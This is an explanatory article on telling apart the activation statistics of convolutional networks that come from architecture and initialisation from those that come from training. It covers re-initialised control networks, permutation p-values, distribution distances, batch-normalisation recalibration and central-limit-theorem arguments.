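# Which activation statistics of convolutional networks come from architecture and which from learning

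## What is a channel's activation distribution, and why ask whether it is learned?

A convolutional neural network, common in image recognition, slides small grids of weights called filters across its input. Each filter produces a new grid of numbers, one per position, called a channel (or "feature map" in many papers). A channel's activation distribution is the distribution of all the numbers that appear in it when the network runs on a large set of images. This distribution has a centre and a spread, may lean to one side, and may contain a few very large values among many small ones.

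Channels in an untrained network, whose weights are random, also have activation distributions, and these already show some of the regularities found in trained networks. A regularity in a trained network therefore can't be credited to training just because training set the weights. Separating the regularities that training creates from those already present takes measurement and some probability theory, and both require exact definitions.

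### From filter to channel

A convolutional layer computes the value of output channel $c$ at position $p$ as

$$z_c(p) = b_c + \sum_k \sum_d w_{c,k,d}\, x_k(p+d)$$

where $x_k$ is input channel $k$, the offset $d$ runs over the cells of the filter, $w_{c,k,d}$ is the weight for that input channel and that cell, and the bias $b_c$ is one number that the layer adds at every position. In the first layer of a network for colour photographs, $k$ runs over red, green and blue. Deeper in, it runs over all the channels of the layer before. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the same sum as one small kernel per input channel, with the results added cell by cell. Two settings change the size of the output grid: the stride, which is the distance between neighbouring positions of the filter, and the padding, a border of zeros around the input.

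Strictly, the formula is a cross-correlation, since a true convolution mirrors the filter first. Dumoulin and Visin point out that the difference stops mattering once the network learns its filters. It also doesn't matter for random filters whose weights are drawn independently from one distribution, because the mirrored filter is just as likely as the original.

The weights have no index $p$ because the layer applies the same filter at every position. This makes it reasonable to pool the values from all positions into one distribution.

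The number $z_c(p)$ is the pre-activation. Most networks then apply ReLU (the rectified linear unit), $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the post-activation. Pooling layers shrink the grid by replacing each small window of values with its maximum or average.

Many networks normalize each channel between the convolution and the ReLU. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) proposed shifting and scaling each channel to have mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of images, then applying a learned scale and shift. In a convolutional layer, the method computes the mean and variance over all positions in all images in the batch. A channel's activation distribution pools values in the same way, but over more images. Because normalization sets the channel's mean and variance, their values before the learned scale and shift provide no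 information about learning.

ReLU networks usually start with He initialisation, introduced in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). It sets every bias to zero and draws each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of input values that one filter multiplies. For a 3×3 filter over 64 input channels, $n = 576$ and the standard deviation is about 0.059. With symmetric weights and zero biases, the pre-activation is symmetric around zero, so ReLU removes half of its mean square. The factor of 2 doubles the weight variance to make up for this loss. Without it, the signal would shrink as it passed through a deep network.

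### A distribution with eight values

For example, a filter might cover two horizontally adjacent pixels, with weight −1 on the left pixel, +1 on the right and bias 0. It computes the right pixel minus the left one, which makes it a crude detector of vertical edges. If we apply it without padding to two grey-scale images of two rows and three columns, it fits in two positions per row and so gives four values per image.

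| | Upper row | Lower row | Pre-activations | Post-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 6 | −1, −1, −1, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 5 |
| Image B | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

The channel's pre-activation distribution over this tiny data set consists of six values of −1, one of 1 and one of 5. Four numbers summarise it:

- The mean is (−6 + 1 + 5)/8 = 0.
- The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, (6 + 1 + 25)/8 = 4.
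- The share of zeros after ReLU is 6/8, or 75%.
- The kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance: (6 + 1 + 625)/8 = 79, and 79/16 ≈ 4.94.

A Gaussian has kurtosis 3 whatever its mean and variance, and heavier tails usually raise the kurtosis. Here a single value, the 5, contributes 625 of the 632 in the sum of fourth powers. This sensitivity to a few extreme values makes kurtosis useful for detecting heavy tails but unreliable in small samples. Batch normalisation over these two images would divide every value by 2 and bring the variance to 1, but the kurtosis would stay at 4.94, because shifting and scaling do not change kurtosis.

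The pooled distribution also hides a difference between the images. Computed separately, the variance is 6.75 for image A and 0.75 for image B. A channel can have a heavy tail simply because it responds strongly to some images and weakly to others.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) collected statistics of this kind for whole layers in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each from a different random initialisation. All four followed the design of AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. For each channel, they computed the mean and standard deviation over all positions in all validation images. They defined sampling a value from a channel as picking a random image and then a random position in the grid. These channels have many more values than the toy one. A first-layer channel has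 55×55 positions, so every image adds 3,025 values.

Within a layer, the most active channels had mean activations one or two orders of magnitude higher than the least active. But when Li and colleagues sorted the means from high to low, the four networks gave roughly the same curve. The curves differed most at the high end. For example, the most active channel of the second layer had a mean of 49 in one network and 120 in another.

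### The inference from "trained" to "learned"

Findings like these don't by themselves show that training produced the regularity. Li and colleagues write of mean activations that "converge to an almost identical distribution" across networks, and the word "converge" suggests that training brought them together. That may be so, but the four trained networks also shared an architecture, an initialisation scheme and a set of images. In four untrained copies, each network's 96 first-layer filters would be independent draws from one distribution. Each layer would apply its filters to the same images, so the 96 channel means would also be independent draws from one distribution, and sorted lists of them would look alike from network to network. Agreement between the curves is therefore weak evidence of learning. The width of the curve might be better evidence, if untrained layers turned out to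 have a narrower one.

Researchers still use this argument. Chapman and Farvardin (2024), in *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, measured long-tailed activations in standard image networks and concluded that a network has to learn the long tail, layer by layer, from natural images. Their main text compares layers and data sets but includes no untrained network. *Filtered Batch Normalization* (2020), a paper on a variant of the normalising step, seems to supply the missing premise by treating pre-activations as Gaussian in any untrained network with Gaussian weights. If that premise holds for the distribution of one channel over images, a heavy tail after training must come from training, but it is not obvious that the premise holds.

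We can see the argument's weakness in a simpler statistic. Suppose someone finds that about half of the post-activations in a layer of a trained network are exactly zero, and concludes that training has taught the network a sparse code, in which each input activates only some of the units.

Flipping the sign of both weights in the edge filter changes the sign of every pre-activation, so the share of zeros after ReLU drops from 75% to 25%. The two shares average 50% whatever the images are, because any value that one filter turns into a zero stays positive under the other. He initialisation sets the biases to zero and is equally likely to draw a filter or its sign-flipped version. So before any training, the expected share of zeros over random draws of the filter is one half, for any images and at any layer (leaving aside places where the whole input patch is zero).

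This applies to the average over a layer's many channels, where the fraction of zeros tends to be near 50%. A single untrained channel can be far from 50%, as the edge filter is. For a single channel to have half zeros, the median of its distribution must be zero. *SparseTrain* (2019), a paper on speeding up training by skipping zeros, gives the condition as a distribution "centered at 0", which is right if the centre means the median. A mean of zero is not enough, since the edge filter has mean 0 and 75% zeros.

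Measurements agree with the calculation. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) reported around 50% exact zeros in the hidden units of fully connected ReLU networks just after initialisation. *Compressing DMA Engine* (Rhu, O'Connor and colleagues, 2017), which aimed to save memory by compressing activations, tracked the share of zeros in AlexNet, a convolutional network, throughout training, using the same 50 images each time. In the first convolutional layer, the share stayed within two percentage points of 50% from the first iteration to the last. A researcher who had only the finished network might have attributed this to learned sparse coding, although about half the values were already zero before the network had learned anything.

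In the other layers, the share of non-zero values fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered, a change that cannot be seen in an untrained network. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (Douglas and Yu, 2018) tracks the same share in networks that started from He initialisation and trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. In a 16-layer VGG-type network, a plain stack of convolutions, only about 20% of the eighth layer's values were above zero at the end of training. That is roughly 30 percentage points below the baseline of one half, a gap attributable to training. The networks that Glorot and colleagues trained on handwritten digits were even further from the baseline, with 83.4% zeros, but part of that gap was deliberate because their training included a penalty that pushes activations towards zero.

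### The same trap elsewhere

The same problem arises elsewhere in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparently significant brain responses using a standard analysis. The paper collects reports of similar results from networks with random weights, for methods ranging from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a decision, to searches for circuits. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the salmon result, but it does not remove effects that are large relative to chance and no larger than in a randomised network, such as the half-zeros layer.

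A measurement can give nearly the same result on a trained and an untrained network even when training has clearly worked. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) fits linear predictors of chemical properties to the internal activations of a model that builds candidate drug molecules. The predictors scored 0.586 for drug-likeness on the trained model and 0.581 on an untrained copy, and the two scores were within 0.036 of each other for every property. Yet only the trained model could generate good molecules. *Position* (2026), which urges interpretability researchers to study how networks develop during training, recommends comparison with the random initialisation as one simple way to start.

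### Where a statistic can come from

Four things determine the activation distribution of a channel in a trained network.

The architecture constrains a channel's activations whatever the weights are. ReLU makes them non-negative, batch normalisation fixes a mean and a variance, and max pooling replaces zeros with any positive neighbour in the window. Rhu and colleagues found that pooling always raised the share of non-zero values.

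The initialisation scheme sets the distribution of the starting weights and biases. The expected share of zero activations is one half because the weights are distributed symmetrically around zero and the biases are zero. If every bias started at a large positive value, the same architecture would produce far fewer zeros.

The images also affect the distribution. The edge filter outputs only zeros on a uniformly grey picture, and large values of both signs on a picture full of sharp edges. Li and colleagues noticed that first-layer filters for broad, slowly varying patterns had much higher activations than filters for fine detail. They attributed this to natural photographs having more energy at low spatial frequencies.

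Training, finally, changes the weights, and with them anything that the other three leave open.

These contributions interact, so they cannot be divided into shares that add up to a whole. For the broad first-layer filters, the difference in activation required both training, which tuned the filters to particular frequencies, and photographs with energy at those frequencies. A statistic can still be classed as structural if the architecture, initialisation scheme and images already fix its value, or as learned if it takes its value only because training changed the weights. The standard way to tell the two apart is to run a re-initialised control, a network with the same architecture but freshly drawn weights, on the same images.

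## How do you use a re-initialised network as a control?

The control compares a statistic from the trained network with the range of that statistic across many untrained networks of the same design. It needs only forward passes, so running twenty or even a hundred untrained networks takes little compute. Most of the effort goes into keeping everything except the weights constant, which normalisation layers make harder.

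### The procedure

1. Fix the images and their preprocessing (resizing, cropping, scaling of pixel values). Use images that the trained network never trained on, and give every network exactly the same ones.
2. Choose the layer, and choose whether to record pre-activations or post-activations.
3. Choose the statistic, and decide how to reduce a layer's many channels to one number, such as the median kurtosis over channels.
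4. Build a new network with the same architecture and draw all its weights from the scheme that the trained network started from.
5. If the architecture includes batch normalisation, recalibrate those layers on images, so that they store the new network's own means and variances.
6. Run the images, compute the statistic for each channel, and reduce the results to the layer's one number.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with at least 20 random seeds. A seed is the starting number of the random generator, so each seed gives a different network.
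8. Compute the same number for the trained network and see where it falls in the spread over seeds.

Step 3 should come before any results, because two statistics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied an early form of this control, re-initialising the layers of an image classifier one after another, starting at the output. Some methods' maps still showed the outline of a bird in the input photograph, and their absolute values stayed correlated with those of the original maps. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

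For step 4, the safest approach is to read the initialisation scheme from the training code. For example, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, started their networks from uniformly distributed weights because that is the default in PyTorch. By default, PyTorch's convolutions also start with small random biases instead of zeros.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula for step 8. If $T$ is the trained network's number and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the numbers from $B$ untrained networks, the p-value is

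$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the untrained networks that equal or exceed the trained one. If training had no effect on the statistic, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ networks, which is why 1 appears in both places. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.048 with 20 seeds and 0.0099 with 100.

The formula detects only unusually high values. A two-sided test, which detects differences in either direction, computes the p-value both ways and doubles the smaller one. With 20 seeds, the smallest possible p-value is then about 0.095, and reaching 0.05 takes 39 seeds. Testing 16 layers with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by 16, takes at least 319 seeds even for a one-sided test.

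A result can be well above chance and still fail this comparison. In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the internal activations of BERT, a language model. They beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from classifiers trained on the activations of 100 re-initialised copies of BERT.

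### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Kurtosis reduces a distribution to a single feature, while a distance compares two distributions as wholes. Let $F(x)$ and $G(x)$ be the shares of values at or below $x$ in the two distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves, and the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between them:

$$D_{KS} = \sup_x |F(x) - G(x)| \qquad\qquad W_1 = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |F(x) - G(x)|\, dx$$

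For two samples of equal size, $W_1$ is the average absolute difference between values of the same rank, which is easy to compute by sorting both samples.

The edge filter from the previous section gave, in sorted order, −1, −1, −1, 5 on image A and −1, −1, −1, 1 on image B. For $x$ between 1 and 5, all of B's values lie below $x$ but only three quarters of A's do, so $D_{KS} = 0.25$. Only the largest values differ, by 4, so $W_1 = 4/4 = 1$. If A's largest value were 50 instead of 5, $D_{KS}$ would stay at 0.25 but $W_1$ would rise to 12.25. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far a tail reaches, so it is better suited to questions about heavy tails.

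Standardising a channel means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If we standardise the values for images A and B separately, both distances drop to zero. Each image gives three equal values and one larger one, so the original distributions differ only in centre and spread.

Standardising activations first is appropriate when the question is about shape, such as whether trained channels have heavier tails. Otherwise $W_1$ can be dominated by the scale of the untrained network, which depends on the constant in its initialisation scheme. Unstandardised values are appropriate when scale itself is of interest, as it was when Li and colleagues compared mean activations. With post-activations, subtracting the mean can cause a problem because ReLU sets many values to exactly zero, and subtracting a different mean from each channel moves those zeros to different values. Two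 channels with the same share of zeros can then be far apart in Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Dividing by a scale without subtracting the mean avoids this.

We can use a distance in this procedure in two ways. We can measure the distance from each standardised channel to a standard Gaussian, which gives one number per channel, and use it as the statistic in step 6. We can also compare two networks directly by measuring the distance between their sets of channel kurtoses. With one trained and 20 untrained networks, we compute each network's average distance to the other 20 and rank the 21 averages. If the trained network has the largest average, the p-value is again 1/21.

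### Why networks are the independent units

A channel with 55×55 positions gives about three million values on 1,000 images, which the textbook Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would treat as independent observations. With two samples of that size, a difference is significant at the 5% level once $D_{KS}$ exceeds roughly 0.001. Two untrained channels with different random filters will usually differ by far more than that, so the test would find a significant difference even without training.

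Activation values aren't independent. Neighbouring positions of a 3×3 filter share six of their nine input cells, and all positions in a photograph share its lighting and subject. Resampling whole images therefore better shows how much the statistic depends on the choice of images. But even unlimited images wouldn't show how much it varies with the random weights, which the control needs to measure, because each untrained network is a single draw of those weights.

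Step 6 ends with one number per layer and network because a layer's channels, of which there may be 512, are not generally independent samples. In the first layer of an untrained network, they are independent draws applied to the same images. In deeper layers, all channels receive their input from the same random earlier layers, so their statistics can rise and fall together from seed to seed. Training also adjusts all the channels of a network jointly.

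Comparing one trained network with 20 untrained ones supports a conclusion only about that trained network. To make a general claim about what training does, you also need several trained networks from different seeds.

### Normalisation layers

During training, batch normalisation uses the current batch's mean and variance and keeps running averages of both. At inference, it uses the stored averages instead. A newly built layer stores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 as placeholders, which leave its input almost unchanged, so an untrained network run in inference mode effectively has no normalisation.

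The mistake matters most after the first ReLU, where all inputs are zero or positive. A random filter whose weights sum to a large positive number gives mostly positive values, and one with a large negative sum gives mostly negative values. Suppose one channel ranges from 1 to 3 and another from −3 to −1. Without working normalisation, ReLU keeps every value of the first and sets every value of the second to zero. Proper normalisation centres both channels, so ReLU leaves each with a mix of zeros and positive values. The mistake doesn't change the first layer's pre-activation kurtosis, because shifting and scaling don't affect kurtosis, but it does change the inputs to later layers.

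The usual remedy is to run images through the new network in training mode without updating any weights, then switch back. By default, each batch in PyTorch replaces a tenth of the stored average, so 35% of the placeholder remains after 10 batches and about half a percent after 50. A plain average over all batches leaves none of it. Guth and colleagues recalibrated one layer at a time, computing the mean and variance on training images before drawing the next layer's weights.

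Copying the trained network's stored values is also wrong. The mean stored for channel 7, for example, describes the trained filter's output, and the re-initialised filter that replaces it has a different mean. Subtracting the old mean shifts the channel by an arbitrary amount.

A full re-initialisation also resets each channel's learned scale and shift, usually to 1 and 0, and returns any learned biases to their starting scheme. Leaving them in place carries learned information into the control. For example, if a normalised channel is roughly Gaussian, a learned shift of −1 with a scale of 1 raises its share of zeros after ReLU from 50% to 84%. A researcher would then find the same sparsity in the "untrained" network and wrongly attribute it to the architecture. Researchers can keep these values on purpose to test whether they alone produce the statistic, but they have to report doing so.

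### Channels have no partners in other networks

Channel 7 in one network does not correspond to channel 7 in another. The initialisation treats all channels of a layer alike, so reordering them (and the next layer's weights to match) gives an equally likely network. Averaging channel 7 over 20 seeds and comparing the average with the trained channel 7 is therefore meaningless. The networks have to be compared on their whole populations of channels, using the median, the 90th percentile, or the sorted list that Li and colleagues used.

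Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, describe the same difficulty for weights. First-layer filters can be compared directly between networks because they all take pixels as input. A second-layer filter combines first-layer channels, which differ from network to network. They therefore find the orthogonal transformation (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that best maps one network's activations onto the other's, and compare the weights after applying it.

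That works for comparing whole layers, but a rotation replaces each channel with a mixture of channels, which changes per-channel statistics such as kurtosis and the share of zeros. For these statistics, comparing populations remains safer.

The trained network's own starting point does have matching channels, because training turned its channel 7, for example, into the trained channel 7. If the initial weights still exist, you can compare the network before and after training channel by channel, but only for a single random initialisation.

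### Graded controls

Re-initialising a network discards everything training did to its weights. If the trained network's activation statistics differ from those of the re-initialised one, the difference could come from the size of the trained weights, correlations among them or their exact arrangement. Other controls narrow this down by keeping some properties of the trained network and randomising the rest.

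| Control | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | Architecture, initialisation scheme, images | All weights |
| Gaussian weights with the learned variance | Overall size of each layer's weights | Individual values and their arrangement |
| Trained weights shuffled within a layer | The exact collection of values in each layer | Which value sits where |
| Gaussian weights with the learned covariance | Size of the weights and correlations between pairs of weights | All structure beyond pairwise correlations |
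| One layer redrawn | Weights of all other layers | Weights of that layer |
| Noise images | All weights | Images |
| Training on random labels | Architecture, images, training method | The link between image and label |

Every control that changes weights needs the same recalibration of batch normalisation as a fresh draw.

Drawing Gaussian weights with the learned variance often adds little to an ordinary re-initialisation. In a plain ReLU network with zero biases, multiplying all of a layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies its pre-activations and ReLU outputs by the same constant, so the kurtosis and the share of zeros stay the same in every layer. If the original scheme was also Gaussian, the control therefore gives the same distribution of these statistics as a fresh draw from that scheme. The control becomes informative when the researcher keeps the trained biases or matches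 the variance separately for each input channel.

### Shuffled weights

Shuffling the weights also preserves the shape of their distribution, including any unusually large values. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) used shuffling in *Neural Redshift* to find out how networks store complicated functions. They trained small fully connected networks to reproduce a 64×64 grey-scale photograph by predicting each pixel's brightness from its coordinates. They measured complexity as the average frequency in the network's output, so fine detail counts as more complex than smooth shading. Training raised the complexity and turned the initially uniform distribution of weights into a long-tailed one.

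Teney and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer after training. ReLU networks fell back to the low complexity they had before training, while networks with other activation functions, such as tanh and sine, kept some of the complexity they had gained in training. They concluded that ReLU networks hold complexity in the precise values and connections of their weights, while the others hold it partly in the weights' magnitudes.

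They also trained networks on high-frequency waves, shuffled the weights, and then continued training on lower frequencies. After this second round, the tanh networks still showed some high-frequency patterns and the ReLU networks showed none, which agrees with their explanation.

These networks were small and had no convolutions, and the images and curves show the effect of shuffling without quantifying it. The experiment also concerned the complexity of the whole function rather than the activation distribution of one channel. It still gives a reason to run both controls in a convolutional network. If shuffled weights reproduce a trained statistic and newly initialised weights do not, the collection of weight values is enough to produce it.

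You can shuffle weights across a whole layer, which gives every filter roughly the same overall weight magnitude, or within each filter, which preserves the differences in magnitude between filters.

### Gaussian weights with the learned covariance

For a layer of 3×3 filters over 64 input channels, the covariance is a 576×576 table of how each pair of weights in a filter varies together across the layer's filters. If weights at neighbouring positions in a filter tend to be similar, the table includes that pattern, and new filters drawn from it will also be smooth.

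Guth and colleagues built whole networks this way and called them Gaussian rainbow networks. In their model, a layer's weight matrix is

$$W_j = G_j\, \hat{C}_j^{1/2}$$

where $G_j$ contains independent standard Gaussian values and $\hat{C}_j$ is the covariance of the weights in layer $j$. Drawing all layers requires one extra step. The learned covariance of layer 2 refers to the trained channels of layer 1, and these no longer exist once layer 1 is random. The procedure therefore draws layer 1, runs the training images through it, and finds the rotation that best aligns the new activations with the trained ones. It applies this rotation to the covariance of layer 2, draws layer 2, and continues upwards.

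They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with scattering networks, a type of convolutional network in which fixed wavelet filters handle the spatial patterns and training adjusts only how the channels mix. At the largest width they tried, the trained network with seven hidden layers classified 92% of test images correctly. The network with redrawn weights reached 85%, or 89% after they retrained its final classifier. Redrawing the weights reduced accuracy more in narrower networks.

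For comparison, Guth and colleagues report that most methods based on untrained convolutional features stay below 83% accuracy. The learned covariance therefore seems to account for much of what these networks learned, but the comparison isn't decisive because they also cite an untrained method that reaches 90%. Accuracy also doesn't show whether individual channels have the same activation distributions, since a redrawn network can preserve the information in a layer while spreading it differently over the channels.

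The weights fit the model fairly well. Random matrices have eigenvalues within a known range. In the sixth layer, more than 25% of the trained weights' eigenvalues fell outside it. After Guth and colleagues divided out the learned covariance, the share fell to 8%, compared with 2% in layer 2 and 4% in layer 4. They also followed one layer during training. Training mostly stretched its initial weights along a few directions and roughly preserved the filters' positions relative to one another, so the trained weights retained much of their random starting point.

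The result does not hold for every network. On ImageNet, Guth and colleagues found the Gaussian model inadequate at the widths used in practice. They add that the model depends on the fixed wavelet filters, because ordinary convolutional networks learn filters tuned to particular orientations and frequencies, which a single Gaussian cannot produce.

A layer with 128 filters provides only 128 examples from which to estimate a 576×576 covariance matrix, so filters drawn from the raw estimate can only be mixtures of those 128 trained filters. Guth and Ménard reduce the estimation error by discarding eigenvalues small enough to have come from the random initialisation alone. With the initial weight variance scaled to 1, the cut-off is $(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2$, where $\gamma$ is the number of weights per filter divided by the number of filters. The cut-off is 4 when the two numbers are equal and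 9.7 for this layer.

### Do trained networks share the same covariance?

A covariance control would be more useful if the learned correlations recurred across trained networks. Guth and Ménard found evidence of this in VGG-type networks. They averaged over channels to get the covariance between the cells of a filter, then extracted its main patterns. From the second layer on, these patterns were much the same at every depth, for 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 filters, and on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also appeared, slightly distorted, after training on random labels.

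They then replaced the learned spatial filters with a fixed set of these patterns and trained only the mixing of channels, which recovered most of the performance. They also report that the channel weights are similar across data sets, though less so. So a control that preserves the correlations between neighbouring cells keeps a feature that training produces in many settings.

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, extended the search for shared structure to more than 1,200 models. They found that the weights of models with the same architecture vary mainly along a few shared directions in each layer, even when trained on different tasks. Most of these models were language models, vision transformers or small add-ons for adapting a language model, though the additional tests included a convolutional network, ResNet-50. The work compares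 weights rather than activations, so it supports the idea of a shared covariance but does not show that the channels behave alike.

*Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (2025) examined how far trained weights move from the simple Gaussian distribution they started with. They moved further in deeper layers, and for Gaussian initialisation the distance roughly doubled from each layer to the next. If this holds for convolutional networks, the choice between a fresh draw and a covariance control will matter most in the later layers.

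### Redrawing one layer, changing the images and changing the labels

Adebayo and colleagues also redrew the weights of single layers while leaving the others as trained. This can change activations only in the redrawn layer and the layers after it, so redrawing layer 6 leaves the activations in layer 5 exactly as they were. Redrawing layer 5 alone shows how random filters respond to inputs from trained layers. It also allows a simpler covariance control, because the inputs to layer 5 stay the same and no rotation is needed. Results from layer 6 onwards are harder to interpret, because the trained filters there now receive inputs they never trained on.

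Replacing the photographs with noise separates the effect of the images from that of the weights. The simplest noise gives each pixel an independent random value with the photographs' mean and variance. Noise that matches the photographs more closely also keeps their mix of coarse and fine patterns but scrambles where those patterns appear, which removes recognisable edges and objects. It is best to run both the trained and untrained networks on photographs and on noise, since a statistic may depend on having both learned filters and natural images. The normalisation layers should keep the values computed on photographs, so that only the input changes.

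Training on random labels takes the most compute of the controls because it requires a new training run. Adebayo and colleagues permuted the labels and trained until the network had memorised more than 95% of them. This network has adapted to the images but cannot have learned any real relation between image and class. A statistic that it shares with the normally trained network may still come from learning, but it does not depend on meaningful labels.

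*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists further controls, including partly trained networks and random rotations of a layer's activations. A rotation works well for per-channel statistics because it preserves the layer's total variance but replaces each channel with a random mixture of channels. If the trained channels have much heavier tails than the mixtures, the heavy tails are specific to the individual channels and not a property of arbitrary directions in the layer's activation space.

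### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher studies a layer with 128 channels in a trained convolutional network. The statistic is the median over channels of the pre-activation kurtosis on 5,000 photographs, and the trained network's value is 9.4. Twenty re-initialised networks, with recalibrated batch normalisation, give these values in sorted order:

4.1, 4.3, 4.4, 4.6, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.3, 5.5, 5.6, 5.8, 6.1, 6.9

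The 20 untrained networks have a mean of 5.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.66. None reaches the trained network's value of 9.4, so the one-sided p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is the smallest value 20 seeds allow. The trained network is about 6.5 standard deviations above the untrained mean, and the p-value understates that distance, so reporting both numbers is more informative than reporting either alone.

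The control also reduces the measured size of the effect. The trained kurtosis is 6.4 above the Gaussian value of 3, but only 4.3 above the kurtosis of untrained networks.

The researcher then adds two graded controls, again with 20 draws each.

| Networks | Mean of the median kurtosis | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 9.4 | – |
| Fresh draws | 5.1 | 4.1 to 6.9 |
| Trained weights shuffled within each layer | 5.3 | 4.3 to 7.0 |
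| Gaussian weights with the learned covariance | 7.0 | 6.2 to 8.1 |

Shuffling the trained weights gives nearly the same kurtosis as drawing new random ones, so the learned weight values have little effect without their arrangement. The learned covariance raises the kurtosis by about 2, but all 20 networks stay below 9.4. The rest of the gap must depend on structure that pairwise correlations don't capture, such as a few filters tuned to particular patterns.

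If the trained value had been 5.9, two of the 20 untrained networks would have exceeded it and the p-value would have been 3/21, or about 0.14. The trained channels would still have had almost twice the kurtosis of a Gaussian, but so would several of the untrained networks.

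## Why would the central limit theorem make untrained channels look Gaussian?

In the invented example, the untrained networks had a median kurtosis of about 5. A common argument predicts a value near 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian, because each pre-activation is a sum of many terms with random weights, and such sums are approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. If this argument applied to a channel's activation distribution, every heavy tail in a trained network would have to come from training.

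The central limit theorem argument applies to the values that one fixed image patch produces across many random networks, but a channel's activation distribution contains the values that many patches produce in one network. Those values can also be close to Gaussian, though only under conditions that photographs mostly don't meet.

### The theorem

Suppose $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are independent random numbers from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and finite variance $\sigma^2$. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of

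$$\frac{X_1 + \dots + X_n - n\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

approaches a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 as $n$ grows, whatever the shape of the original distribution.

The sum may not become Gaussian if its terms are strongly dependent. In the extreme case where they all equal $X_1$, the sum is $nX_1$ and keeps the shape of a single term. If the terms have infinite variance, the sum can stay heavy-tailed however many terms it has. Multiplying the terms by weights also gives them different variances, and the sum may not become Gaussian if a few large terms dominate it.

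For kurtosis, we can calculate how quickly the sum becomes Gaussian. If each independent term has kurtosis $\kappa$ and the weights $w_i$ are fixed, the weighted sum has kurtosis

$$\kappa_{\text{sum}} = 3 + (\kappa - 3)\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

The fraction of the inputs' excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) that remains after summing $n$ terms is $1/n$ for equal weights and averages $3/(n+2)$ for Gaussian ones. A 3×3 filter over red, green and blue sums 27 terms, so with Gaussian weights the fraction averages about 0.10. If pixel values were independent, 27 terms would therefore be enough to make first-layer channels nearly Gaussian.

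### One patch, many networks

We can number the $n$ input values under the filter at one position $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and call them the patch $x$. With zero bias, the pre-activation is $z = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Suppose we keep the patch fixed and redraw the weights many times from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. Each term $w_i x_i$ is then Gaussian with variance $s^2 x_i^2$, and a sum of independent Gaussians is exactly Gaussian:

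$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\; s^2 \|x\|^2\right), \qquad \|x\|^2 = \sum_i x_i^2$$

This doesn't need the central limit theorem or a large $n$, and would hold even for a filter covering a single pixel. But the variance depends on the patch. Under He initialisation $s^2 = 2/n$, so a patch whose 27 values all equal 0.5 gives a variance of 0.5, and one whose values all equal 0.1 gives 0.02.

The theorem is needed when the initial weights aren't Gaussian. PyTorch's default weights are uniform, with kurtosis 1.8. The kurtosis formula still applies if we swap the roles of weights and pixels, and it gives 2.96 for an evenly lit patch of 27 values. The Gaussian approximation is poor only if a few pixels hold most of the patch's squared norm $\|x\|^2$.

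In deeper layers, the inputs to a filter also depend on random weights, so the simple derivation no longer works. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, dealt with this in two steps. They first held all earlier layers fixed, which makes the inputs constants again. With Gaussian weights and biases, the pre-activations are then exactly Gaussian, and their covariance depends on the earlier layers only through the averages

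$$K(p,p') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k(p)\, y_k(p')$$

where $y_k(p)$ is the post-activation of input channel $k$ at position $p$, $N$ is the number of input channels, and $p$ and $p'$ may lie in different images. The covariance between two pre-activations of the same channel is

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(z(p), z(p')\big) = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2 \sum_d v_d\, K(p+d,\, p'+d)$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the biases, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the sum of the variances of all the weights in one filter. He initialisation gives each of the filter's $n$ weights a variance of $2/n$, so $\sigma_w^2 = 2$. The share of $\sigma_w^2$ in filter cell $d$ is $v_d$, which is 1/9 for each cell of an ordinary 3×3 filter.

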